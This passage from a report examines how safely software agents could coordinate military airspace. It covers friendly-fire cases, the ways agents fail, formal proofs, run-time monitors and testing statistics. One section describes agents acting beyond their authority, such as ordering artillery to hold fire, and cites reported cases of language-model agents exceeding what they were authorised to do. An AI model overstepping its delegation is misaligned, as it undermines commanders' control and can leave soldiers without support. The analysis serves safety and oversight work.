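A well-connected agent would probably have made the collision less likely that night and might have prevented it, but the evidence does not support the claim that it would "never" have happened. The test that Niles described involved fighters in a military exercise, so it provides little evidence of how the system would perform at a civil tower, with a faulty altimeter, a missing broadcast and a pilot who was sure he could see the other aircraft.

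### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

In the most recent case, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relied on that statement for the three aircraft and gave no cause.

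The unofficial accounts go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down the jets. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) attributed a similar Wall Street Journal account to three people familiar with initial reports. Initial reports of friendly fire are often wrong, and these had already replaced an earlier theory that ground-based missiles were responsible.

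If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, identification failed at some point, but nobody has published what he knew. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder, then identify the aircraft by eye if no friendly code comes back. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' identification equipment was switched on. If someone else knew where the friendly aircraft were and the pilot didn't, a software coordinator might have helped, as it might have in 1994. If the F-15Es were sending no code and the coordinator relied on codes, it would have made the same mistake as the pilot. Until investigators publish their findings, the case is not evidence for or against software coordinators.

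The previous day, an Iranian drone that U.S. radar had not detected killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, according to an Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. A coordinator that requires more proof before anyone fires will protect more friendly aircraft, but it may also let more drones through.

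### Failures that software agents add

Software would remove some human weaknesses, such as fatigue. The supervisor in the Washington tower had been in that role for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB thought his alertness had probably declined. However, agents can fail in ways that a team of controllers usually doesn't.

*A shared wrong picture* makes agents agree on an error. Suppose three agents each have their own sensor, which misses a drone one time in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all three agents miss the same drone one time in a million. If they instead share one feed with the same miss rate, they all miss it one time in a hundred, 10,000 times as often. Their agreement would look like confirmation to a coordinator who did not know they shared a feed.

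Faster sharing gives people less time to catch such an error. Military Times reported that the head of U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command told senators AI tools had cut the time needed to get intelligence about Iranian threats to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A mistaken report about a friendly helicopter would arrive just as fast. The commander said the faster delivery had saved many aircraft, which is plausible, though he was praising his own command's work.

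*Chains of corrections* arise when several agents fix the same problem at once. Suppose two drones are 400 metres apart and need to be 500 metres apart. Each drone's agent moves its own drone 100 metres away, and the gap becomes 600. Both agents are also programmed to keep their drones close to the planned routes, so each now removes the 100 metres of excess, and the gap returns to 400. The agents can repeat this cycle until a drone runs out of fuel.

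If k agents each correct a fraction g of the error at the same moment, the next error is (1 − kg) times the last one. Two agents that each correct half of the error remove it in one step, because 1 − 2 × ½ is zero. Two that each correct all of it reverse the error without shrinking it. If a third agent, which manages the whole volume, also makes a full correction, the error doubles and changes direction each time. With a target gap of 500 metres, a gap of 400 metres becomes 700 and then 100, so the drones end up closer than they started even though every agent worked as designed.

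Delayed position reports make this worse, because an agent may respond to a gap that another agent has already corrected. A version of the same failure occurred at Überlingen, where the human controller and TCAS each issued instructions to resolve the conflict without accounting for the other's.

*Many copies can make the same mistake* because they run the same program. Suppose a commander issues a new rule on how far loitering munitions must stay from helicopters, and 50 human coordinators each have a 2 percent chance of misreading it. On average one will get it wrong, and more than five almost never will. If the 50 are copies of one program with a 2 percent chance of containing the wrong reading, the average is still one, but either none or all of them will be wrong. A human coordinator might query a neighbour's odd clearance, but a copy with the same misreading is unlikely to flag it.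 A second copy is therefore a good backup if a computer breaks, but offers little protection against a faulty rule in the program.

*Confident answers outside the trained conditions* are a danger mainly for agents that learn from examples. A program that has learned to sort tracks into jets, helicopters, drones and missiles will put a drifting balloon into one of those four groups, and may report a high probability. That probability measures only how well the track fits the groups the program knows, so it can be high even when the right group is missing. The Patriot's software used written criteria, but a similar error killed the Tornado's crew when their aircraft met the criteria for a missile.

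A coordinator can detect some of this by comparing an agent's predictions with what happens. If the agent reports 95 percent confidence that each drone will be within 100 metres of its predicted position, about one prediction in twenty should miss. Six or more misses in twenty would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 sets of predictions, if the errors are independent. Errors on a single flight are rarely independent because the same wind affects them all, so the check works best with predictions for different aircraft. It can't reveal a problem until the first few predictions have failed.

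*False data from an adversary* exploit an agent's predictability. An enemy who can make an agent register an aircraft that does not exist may be able to close a volume of air without firing a shot. Hiding a real aircraft or falsifying its position may cause a collision. People can be deceived too, but they often become suspicious when a report makes no sense, whereas an agent runs only the checks its designers gave it. A false message also does more damage if many agents relay it, because each retransmission can look like a separate report.

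*Action beyond the authority given* can occur even when the agent has the facts right. Suppose a commander tells an agent to minimise the casualty helicopter's delay. The fastest solution may be to order the artillery battery to hold its fire, and an agent that can send that order may do so. The battery's crew would see a correctly formatted order and might not know that the agent had no right to issue it. If they obeyed, the patrol would lose its fire support. In 2026, AI developers reported cases in which language-model agents had gone beyond the tasks and systems their operators had authorised.

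Smaller oversteps are harder to recognise. An agent with permission to move drones might send the patrol's only drone home. That would remove the conflict and stay within the wording of the delegation, but the patrol could no longer see the enemy. An agent that has lost its link might keep granting leases after its authority to do so has expired.

Each of these failures usually leaves a trace before aircraft lose separation, but someone has to be recording the right data to see it.

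| Failure | Earliest visible sign |
|---|---|
| Shared wrong picture | One independent source, such as a pilot or a separate radar, disagrees with all the agents, or several agents' tracks jump at the same moment |
| Chains of corrections | An aircraft receives a second change that reverses the first, with no new traffic to explain it |
| Many copies making the same mistake | Units far apart report the same odd clearance or refusal soon after an update or a new rule |
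| Confident answers outside the trained conditions | Aircraft miss their predicted positions more often than the agent's stated error allows, while its stated confidence stays high |
| False data from an adversary | A track moves in a way no real aircraft could, or an aircraft's reported position differs from where radar or an observer places it |
| Action beyond the authority given | The agent drafts or attempts a message of a type, or to a recipient, that its delegation does not cover |

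## What must be proved about an agent before it is trusted

A force needs some assurance that an agent will work correctly before switching it on, because a coordinator who notices that it has gone wrong may have only seconds to act. Trials show how the agent behaved in the cases tested, while a mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought of. However, a proof can only establish a requirement that someone has stated exactly.

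### Six requirements

"Keep everyone safe" is too vague to prove. The following statements are exact enough once a commander fills in the distances and times.

| Requirement | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Separation | At every moment, every two airspace users are at least the required distance apart, horizontally or in height |
| Exclusive use | At every moment, at most one user holds each volume |
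| Authority | Every clearance falls under a written delegation that is in force at that moment and covers that volume, that user and that action |
| Lost link | Within a stated time after a link fails, every affected user is in a state that the commander approved beforehand, such as circling in a reserved volume |
| Answers | Within a stated time, every request receives a grant, a refusal with a reason, or a referral to a person |
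| Reconstruction | Anyone with the agent's log can rerun a decision and get the same result |

A rule that an agent must reply needs a deadline, such as 30 seconds, so that a log can show whether the agent complied. If the agent only has to reply "eventually", no log can prove that it broke the rule, because it could still reply later.

The agent must give a reason for each refusal, because otherwise it could satisfy the whole table by refusing every request and coordinating nothing. The reason should be something a person can check, such as a conflicting lease.

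A decision can be reconstructed only if the log contains everything that influenced it: the position reports as the agent received them, the version of the rules, and any random numbers the program used. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the log should also record its output.

### Three methods of proof

*Model checking* tests a requirement in every state a system can reach. A program starts from the initial state, finds every state that one step could lead to, and repeats this from each new state until there are no more. If a state breaks the requirement, the program lists the steps that led there, which helps designers find the mistake. The method works best on small systems and simplified models of large ones, because the number of states grows quickly. Three airspace volumes that are each free or leased to one of five users have 216 combinations, while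 ten volumes and fifty users have about 10 to the power of 17.

In *theorem proving*, a person builds an argument from stated assumptions, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. An argument that begins "for any two users" holds however many users there are. The method takes skilled labour, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the requirement is false.

*Reachability analysis* calculates a region that contains every position an aircraft could reach by a given time. For example, a helicopter flying at 55 to 65 metres per second will have covered 1,650 to 1,950 metres after 30 seconds, so it cannot yet have reached a firing zone more than 1,950 metres away. The calculation usually overestimates the region to be safe, so it can predict conflicts that could never happen.

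### Why two leases cannot overlap

Some useful proofs can be done by hand in a few lines, such as a proof that two agents cannot both lease the valley's east slope at the same time, even if a jammer has cut the link between them.

Suppose the special operations team's agent, which takes over if the battalion's agent loses contact, is also the one that renews the battalion's right to grant leases. It stamps each renewal with the time on its own clock and records the stamp before sending it. Call the latest stamp R. The proof needs three assumptions:

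- Every lease from the battalion's agent ends by the time the clock of the drone that holds it reads R + 60 seconds.
- The team's agent grants no lease on the slope until its own clock reads at least R + 61 seconds.
- No two clocks in the system ever differ by more than one second, and nobody sets a clock back.

The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that, at some moment, a lease from each agent is valid.
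2. The battalion's lease has not ended, so the clock of the drone that holds it reads less than R + 60.
3. The team's agent has already granted a lease, so its clock reads at least R + 61.
4. The two clocks therefore differ by more than one second, which contradicts the third assumption. The two leases cannot both be valid.

This result holds however slowly messages travel, and even if they never arrive. If a renewal gets lost, the battalion's agent has only an older stamp, so its leases end sooner. But if the team's agent restarts and loses its record of R, it must wait 61 seconds before granting anything. It must also not return the right to the battalion's agent while one of its own leases is still running.

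### When the lease ends before the aircraft leaves

The proof does not cover where the drones are. Suppose a slow drone facing a headwind needs 100 seconds to leave the slope, and it enters at time R with a 60-second lease. Even if it turned for the exit at once, it would still be inside for 40 seconds after the lease ended. The team's agent may send in another drone at R + 61, so the two could share the slope for 39 seconds, although only one would have a valid lease.

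All four steps of the proof are still correct. The mistake was to equate holding a volume with having a lease on it. A user should count as holding a volume if it has a lease on it or is inside it.

The repair uses the exit time, E, the longest the user could need to get out, including any delay before it starts to move. The agent admits a user only if E is shorter than the lease. If the user has received no renewal by E seconds before the lease ends, it must start to leave. It is then outside when the lease ends, so the four steps work again with "is inside the slope" in place of "has a valid lease".

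Under the repaired rule, a drone with an exit time of 100 seconds cannot use a 60-second lease. With a 180-second lease, it could work on the slope for 80 seconds before it had to leave or get a renewal. The team's agent would then have to wait 181 seconds after a split instead of 61. A force could shorten that wait by dividing the slope into smaller volumes, which drones can leave faster, or by keeping slow drones out.

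The same rule covers artillery, with the 40-second flight of a shell as E.

The repaired proof depends on an accurate value of E. A helicopter loading a casualty has no reliable exit time, so the agent still needs confirmation that the helicopter has left.

### NASA's automated airport sequencer

NASA dealt with similar problems in the early 2000s, when it designed the Small Aircraft Transportation System for airports with no control tower or radar. In bad weather, these airports admit one aircraft at a time. The system would let up to four approach at once. Pilots would keep their aircraft apart, while an automated module on the ground granted entry, set the landing order and assigned each aircraft a place to hold if it had to abandon its landing. The module would do a small part of an on-scene coordinator's job.

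In *Modeling and Verification of an Air Traffic Concept of Operations*, Muñoz, Dowek and Carreño (2004) represented the scheme much like a board game, with 15 zones and 24 kinds of move. In a few minutes, their search program found and checked all 2,811 states reachable from an empty airspace. They also proved the program correct. The ready-made model checkers they tried could not handle the model.

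The final design never had more than four arriving aircraft, and an aircraft that abandoned its landing always had a free altitude to hold at. The aircraft could not deadlock, and if the module stopped admitting traffic, the airspace always emptied.

The original design did not pass the analysis, which found nine issues, including one major flaw. For example, one rule gave an aircraft a new holding place only as it neared the old one, which allowed situations the designers had meant to exclude. The corrected rule assigns the new place as soon as the aircraft abandons its landing. The designers accepted all ten of the team's recommendations.

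Because the model contained no distances or speeds, it could not show that the aircraft stayed far enough apart. *Formal Analysis of the Operational Concept for the Small Aircraft Transportation System* (Muñoz, Carreño and Dowek, 2006) added them and proved 117 statements about spacing. The main argument compares the slowest possible leader with the fastest possible follower. Suppose an approach is 15 nautical miles long, and an aircraft may start only when the one ahead has a lead of 6 miles. The leader's remaining 9 miles take at most six minutes, at the lowest permitted speed of 90 knots. In that time the follower can cover at most 12 miles, at the highest permitted speed of 120 knots, so it is still at least 3 miles behind when the leader finishes.

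The guarantee depends on that range of speeds. At 150 knots, the follower would cover all 15 miles in the same six minutes and reach the runway at the same time as the leader. Aircraft in the valley fly at a wider range of speeds. If a helicopter at 60 metres per second followed a drone at 30 along the same 4-kilometre route, it would have to wait until the drone had flown 2.5 kilometres to stay at least 1 kilometre behind it.

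The 2006 analysis also covered the loss of the automated module. When that happens, new arrivals stop and aircraft already approaching continue in their existing order. The search confirmed that each of these aircraft would still have somewhere to hold. This proves that a lost-link requirement is met, but it doesn't cover a pilot who flies to the wrong holding place. The analysis included only some of the abnormal conditions that NASA had identified.

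A proof about a model is useful only if the model matches the real procedures. Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that no formal method can establish this match, and they relied instead on extensive discussions with the scheme's designers.

### Proofs for drone traffic

*SkyTrakx* (Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues, 2020) verified a protocol that resembles leasing. Each drone sends an airspace manager program a request for a series of regions and the times when it will occupy them. The manager approves the request only if it does not overlap with anything another drone holds.

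The proof of exclusive use has two parts. The first shows that the airspaces in the manager's records never overlap, and the second shows that no drone's own record of its airspace ever extends beyond what the manager has recorded for it. A verification tool proved the first part automatically, but it could not represent continuous time or communication delays, so the researchers proved the second part by hand.

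The proof assumes that everyone has the same clock and that no drone leaves its regions. Reachability analysis of simulated flights provided regions that a drone would be unlikely to leave. On one simulated circuit, ten drones needed 169 seconds with close-fitting regions and 485 with large, simple ones. However, the manager had to check about five times as many regions per second when they were close-fitting.

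Hsieh and colleagues also proved that a drone can always find a plan the manager will accept, provided its route avoids the places where other drones will finish. This is because the drone can postpone its flight until all the others have arrived. The proof is valid, but a flight delayed that long would be of little use to a wounded soldier.

Proving that agents will meet a deadline is harder when messages can be delayed. *Formal Guarantees of Timely Progress for Distributed Knowledge Propagation* (Paul, Patterson and Varela, 2021) studies aircraft that admit each other to shared airspace without a central manager. After each admission, every aircraft must learn the new set of flight plans and learn that all the others know it. This takes four messages per aircraft.

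The researchers had already proved that the exchange eventually finishes, but nobody can prove a firm deadline if delays can be any length. They therefore calculated probabilities, which could support a statement such as "98 percent of exchanges finish within 5 seconds". An aircraft could then limit its proposals to flights that start more than 5 seconds later.

The calculation assumes that delays follow particular random patterns, that every message eventually arrives, and that no aircraft sends false information. A jammer can invalidate the first two assumptions, and a captured radio can invalidate the third. An agent cannot guarantee an answer over a jammed link, so the requirement must also specify that users treat silence beyond the stated time as a refusal and stay out.

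### ACAS X and the cost of changing a rule

The best-known proofs about collision avoidance concern ACAS X, a family of systems designed to succeed TCAS. TCAS follows a large set of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing any of these rules can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict, so even small changes require extensive analysis. ACAS X instead scores every possible piece of advice in each situation and gives the pilot the highest-scoring one.

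*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes the form of one ACAS X safety theorem. The aircraft start in a situation where the current advice is safe. A cycle then repeats any number of times: the system keeps its advice or replaces it with advice that passes the same safety test, the pilot responds, and the aircraft move. According to the theorem, the aircraft never collide. The proof relies on assumptions such as how quickly the pilot reacts, so it does not cover a pilot who reacts more slowly than assumed.

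Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a verification of ACAS X in 2015 and compared it with the version then in development. In some cases, the system's advice conflicted with their theorem. This form of the theorem covers advice that never needs correcting, but the real system can issue a correction, so a conflict doesn't mean the aircraft would have collided. The conflicts gave the system's developers specific cases to examine.

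The verification included two formulas for when advice is safe. They are equivalent only under certain conditions, so the researchers had to transfer the proof from one to the other by hand. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* presents a method that makes that transfer much easier.

An on-scene coordinator's rules would probably change often during a campaign. A programmer who rewrites a rule in a seemingly equivalent form may invalidate the proof without noticing. The force would therefore have to repeat or transfer the proof after every update, and a faster way to do this could matter as much as the original proof.

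### Why a large learned planner resists proof

The original ACAS X tables require hundreds of gigabytes of memory, while a modern flight computer may have half a gigabyte. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space, but they must then prove that a network gives the same advice as its table.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. A common type of unit passes on a positive number but turns a negative one into zero, so it has two modes. A small network with five layers of 50 such units has 2^250 combinations of modes, or about 10^75. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

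*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prove properties of neural networks. The tool Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS X networks. A later comparison found that no available tool could both settle whether any given property holds and handle larger networks.

Christensen and colleagues tested another approach on simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. They compared a network's advice with the table at every point and stored the table's advice wherever the two differed. The system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the situation isn't among them. The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the table, and the corrections raised that to 100 percent. The network and corrections together took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than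 ten times less for vertical ones.

The guarantee applies only at the points in the table, but real encounters can also fall between those points. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions, though only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time remaining. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

This approach would not work for a planner that manages the whole valley. Five users have 30 position and velocity values in total, and allowing just ten settings for each value would give 10^30 points to check. The ACAS X table defines the right advice, but no such table shows whether to move the drone or the helicopter in every situation, so there would also be nothing to check the points against. Researchers could still try to prove narrower properties, such as that the planner never sends a drone into an active firing zone,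 but even that would be very hard for a planner with millions of units.

### How a run-time monitor moves the burden

A force can avoid having to prove anything about the planner if it lets a smaller program check every instruction before it goes out. This run-time monitor asks three questions:

- Does the delegation cover this instruction?
- Does the user hold every volume that the instruction would take it into?
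- If the user follows the instruction until the next check, will it still have a safe way out?

If all three answers are yes, the monitor sends the instruction. If any answer is no, it blocks the instruction and, if the aircraft is in danger, substitutes a *fallback*, such as turning back to a reserved holding volume.

The monitor must act while the drone still has a way out. Suppose a drone is flying towards a firing zone at 30 metres per second and needs 200 metres to turn round. Its reported position may be wrong by 100 metres, and it flies another 30 metres between checks. The monitor must intervene by the time the drone appears to be 330 metres from the zone. A drone 150 metres away is still outside the zone but can no longer turn in time.

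The proof has the same structure as the ACAS X theorem. The drone begins with a safe way out, and the monitor allows only instructions that preserve one until the next check, so the drone always has a way out, whatever the planner proposes. Someone still has to prove that the monitor's calculations are correct and that the fallback works from every situation the monitor permits. The planner must also be unable to bypass the monitor. This is much easier than analysing a learned planner, because the monitor never has to find a good plan.

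*Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes software of this kind that NASA flew on two Sikorsky helicopters. It connected experimental planning and collision-avoidance programs to the aircraft and was designed to use several monitors to limit what untrusted software could do. Only one experimental program was active at a time, so the flights did not show how the software would handle two that disagreed. In some early flights, the automation made the aircraft oscillate, a fault that a monitor checking each instruction separately could miss.

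A fallback also has to suit the terrain. One of the programs was ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters and similar aircraft. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* reports that pilots never overrode its most urgent advice in 33 test encounters, although they found several instances of that advice unacceptable. Those flights were over water, at 1,500 to 3,000 feet. In an earlier simulation, pilots overrode such advice relatively often, partly because of nearby terrain. A turn that is safe over water could send a helicopter into the side of the valley. NASA's software also did not carry out the advice automatically in the encounters at 20 knots, which is closer to the speed of a helicopter about to land.

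### What a monitor cannot fix

A monitor that receives the same position reports as the planner will share its errors. If a drone is missing from the air picture, both programs will treat its airspace as empty, and the monitor will approve a collision course. The proof remains valid because a complete air picture was one of its assumptions.

Known uncertainty about an aircraft's position is easier to handle than an aircraft that no sensor has detected. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS gives no avoidance advice when another aircraft's track is highly uncertain, while ACAS X accounts for a range of possible positions. Neither can allow for an undetected aircraft. Giving the monitor a separate source of information, such as an observer at the landing site, would provide some protection.

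Crowded airspace may have no safe action available. If drones at the same height must stay 500 metres apart, at most seven fit side by side across the three-kilometre valley, and a monitor cannot make room for an eighth at that height. Fallbacks can also conflict. If a jammer cuts off all seven drones at once and each is programmed to climb to the same holding volume, they could collide because they followed their fallbacks.

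The agent should therefore reserve a separate exit route for each user before admitting it, and refuse entry when no route is left. The lost-link requirement then limits traffic in the valley even when every link is working.

A monitor may also approve a poor plan. If the planner keeps air traffic apart by making a wounded soldier wait behind a survey drone, the monitor has no basis for intervening unless someone has given it the commander's priorities.

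Even a mature safety system leaves some risk. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft carried it.

### Aviation standards for learned components

Civil aviation grades airborne software by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Software at the higher levels needs more evidence. Under the established standards, developers are expected to work through planned phases and document each one, which fits poorly with training a network on data, testing it and training it again.

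According to Christensen and colleagues, developers have shown that some learned components, such as a program that recognises runway signs, can meet the conventional requirements up to level C. The usual verification methods are not enough for levels A and B.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration have both issued initial guidance. EASA's guidance adds "learning assurance" to the usual development process. A developer must put measurable limits on how well the component generalises beyond its training data, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions, including rare cases. Statistical testing alone cannot meet these requirements, because no finite set of tests covers every input.

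AS6983, the industry standard for learned components, comes from a joint American and European committee, and Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in August 2026. For run-time monitors, the standards body ASTM International has already published guidelines (F3269), which NASA followed for its helicopter software. The most practical approach at present is therefore to build the monitor to conventional standards and treat the learned planner as untrusted.

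Military forces generally approve their own aircraft and software, so civil guidance may not bind them. NASA likewise gave its own airworthiness approval for the helicopter flights. So a commander could receive an agent that no civil regulator has examined. Before accepting it, the commander should ask for the assumptions behind each proof, including how long every type of aircraft needs to leave a volume of airspace, and have someone check those figures in the terrain where the agent will be used.

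## How much testing is needed and what trials have shown

Every proof about an agent rests on assumptions, such as how quickly a drone can leave a volume of air or how far two clocks drift apart. A force can check those assumptions only by running the agent and recording what happens. Testing also provides the main evidence where nobody can prove how the agent will behave, as with a large learned planner. But the worst failures should be very rare, so a short trial will usually end without one even if the agent is too dangerous to use.

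### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a failure means that the agent lets two airspace users lose their required separation, and that failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). Testers who have seen no failures can rule out any rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest rate still consistent with the test is therefore about

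λ = 3/n

If an agent runs for n hours without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at 3/n per hour. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the bound is 1 failure in 333 hours. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years of continuous operation for one agent or 125 days for a hundred copies.

A failure rate of 1 per 100,000 hours is less strict than it sounds, because fifty agents on duty around the clock for a year would work a combined 438,000 hours and fail about four times.

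If one failure occurs during the test, the total time needed rises to about 474,000 hours. An agent that exceeds the requirement can still fail the test. An agent that fails once in 300,000 hours on average is three times better than required, yet it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to be about 28 times better than required.

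In the British examinations of the Bluebird agents, ninety minutes without a loss of separation ruled out only rates above two losses an hour. The examiners learned more from the agents' failures to *ensure* separation, which were common enough to appear in such a short test.

Hours are a poor measure of testing if most of them are quiet, but the rule of three also works for events. If an agent resolves 300 conflicts without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate above 1 percent per conflict. Suppose a helicopter and a fire mission compete for the same airspace once in 50 hours. Then 300,000 hours would include about 6,000 such cases, enough to show that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 2,000 of them if it resolves them all. Testers could not use the same number of hours over an empty desert to estimate how often the agent would fail in a valley where these conflicts occur.

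A run-time monitor, which checks each instruction before it goes out, can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous instruction less than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those. If the two programs fail independently, a dangerous instruction gets out less than once in 100,000 hours. Testers could support the planner's figure with 3,000 hours without a dangerous instruction, and the monitor's with 300 dangerous instructions, all of them blocked. The planner would take about 300,000 hours to produce that many, so testers would have to write them. The calculation does not hold if both programs depend on the same air picture, because their failures would then not be independent.

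### What simulation can add

Simulation makes it practical to test for many hours. Pepper and colleagues report that their model of British airspace runs one sector at 50 times real time. At that speed, a single computer would simulate 300,000 hours in 250 days, and a hundred computers would take two and a half days.

Those hours are evidence only about failures that the simulator can produce. Suppose an agent completes three million simulated hours without a failure, which gives an upper bound of one failure per million hours. If the simulator has no aircraft with broken transponders, and such aircraft cause one failure every 10,000 hours in the field, the agent's real failure rate is still about one per 10,000 hours, and more hours in the same simulator would not reveal it.

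Testers should therefore compare the simulator with real operations before counting its hours. Its position errors, radio delays and pilot responses should match the recorded ones, including the unusual ones, and its mix of traffic should resemble what the agent will handle. The agent's developers should not have seen the scenarios before the test. If the simulator fails this comparison, its hours without failures should not count, but it is still useful for finding faults, because a failure in a plausible scenario needs fixing however rare the scenario is.

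Testers can also use simulation to concentrate on rare events. Suppose a radio fails during a fire mission once in 1,000 hours of real operation. Testers can make it fail in every simulated run. If 10,000 runs produce two losses of separation, the agent loses separation in about 1 in 5,000 radio failures, or about once in 5 million hours of operation. The hourly rate depends on how often radios really fail. If jamming causes a failure every 10 hours, the same agent will lose separation about once in 50,000 hours.

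An enemy makes this kind of calculation less reliable, because jamming and deception have no fixed rate. A dangerous combination of false tracks might arise by chance once in a million simulated hours, but an enemy who discovers it can reproduce it repeatedly, so random simulation can't measure this risk. A force would need people to search for such combinations before the enemy finds them, and even if they found none, the force could not calculate from that how often one would occur.

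Human confusion is also hard to simulate. In November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the U.S. Department of the Air Force's studies and analysis office, said the service did not really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He suggested that AI models of individual commanders and operators might help. The Air Force had already asked companies for wargames in which a software agent plays every participant.

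Language models could give an airspace agent more realistic simulated partners, such as a battery commander who misunderstands a message. But someone would first have to show that the simulated commander makes the kinds of mistakes a real one does, because a model that always reads the whole message would make a coordination system look safer than it is.

### When an update resets the count

The rule of three assumes that the same software ran for all n hours. An update may introduce a new fault, so the safest assumption is that the count goes back to zero. If a force updates its agents every two weeks, each agent can run for at most 336 hours between updates, and the force would need nearly 900 agents running continuously to reach 300,000 hours before the next update.

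If developers can show that a new screen colour has no effect on the agent's decisions, the earlier test hours should still count. But a new rule for loitering munitions affects decisions directly, and retraining a learned planner can affect all of them. If an agent uses a language model on a supplier's computers, the supplier could change the model without telling the force, so the contract should require a fixed version.

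Testers can recover part of the count by replaying old cases. If the agent's log holds everything needed to reconstruct its decisions, they can feed the recorded inputs to the new version. If the new version makes all the same decisions, it would have had the same clean record, so the old bound applies to it too. This works only if the developers did not use those recordings to build the update. Once the new version makes a different decision, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and testers have to simulate the rest.

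DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes a push by U.S. Air Force officials for "disposable software", which would let the service swap one company's tool for a better one more often. This is sensible for a tool that only advises, since a person still judges each suggestion. For an agent that acts alone, every swap could discard the evidence that justified letting it act. The Air Force could limit this loss by replacing the planner but keeping the monitor that checks its instructions, though a new planner might propose kinds of instruction that the monitor has never had to check.

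### ASTARTE and airspace deconfliction

The military trials that come closest to the on-scene coordinator's job are those of ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme in 2021 with the Army and the Air Force to let aircraft, drones and long-range fires use the airspace above an Army division at the same time. Raytheon developed the software.

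An early test dealt only with the air picture. Shephard Media's *US battle labs assess AI-based programme for airspace deconfliction* (2022) reports that the Air Force defined success as systems at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, receiving every friendly air track sent from a battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada. An agent needs those tracks, but receiving them all does not show that it can keep the aircraft apart.

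In a demonstration at Fort Leavenworth in late 2022, the Army's airspace planning software sent the ASTARTE planner requests for routes, each with a start point, an end point, timings and a range of heights. The planner returned complete routes through or around the published coordination measures, allowing for when each was active. DARPA (2023) reported that the software separated friendly missiles, artillery fire, and manned and unmanned aircraft in a simulated battle while avoiding enemy fire. The programme manager, Paul Zablocky, said the software could create complex alternative routes in seconds.

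DARPA's announcement did not give the number of routes, the smallest distance between any two users, or the number of requests for which the planner found no answer, and it did not compare the software with a human team. The demonstration is good evidence that the planner could exchange data with the Army's software and produce routes quickly, but it is weak evidence about safety because a planner with a high failure rate could still succeed in one simulation.

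DARPA planned to begin live tests in the summer of 2023. Army Recognition's *US Military tests ASTARTE system for rapid tactical execution in congested battlefield* (2023) dates an experiment at Nellis to that year. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* reports that the software in the experiment received simulated data and live data from aircraft in Red Flag, a large air combat exercise. Soldiers and airmen played the staff of an Army division's joint air-ground coordination centre, and air battle managers played a ground control unit.

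The people in that experiment were role-playing, and the Air Force described no aircraft that changed course on the software's advice. It is unclear whether this was the live test that DARPA had planned or a step towards it. Users reportedly relied much less on older command systems than in earlier tests and said they better understood how ASTARTE carried out its tasks. Greater reliance on ASTARTE is an improvement only if the software is reliable, and the Air Force reported no error rate by which to judge that.

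The participants also worked on a plan to transfer the programme to the Army and the Air Force. Neither service appears to have published what happened next, or any results from flights in which ASTARTE kept aircraft apart.

### DASH-2 and the dispute over usable plans

The best-known figures on military planning software come from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which the U.S. Air Force's 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts in Las Vegas. In each of the 2025 sprints, companies had about two weeks to build a tool for one small part of an air battle manager's work, and officers and airmen then tried the tools in simulation.

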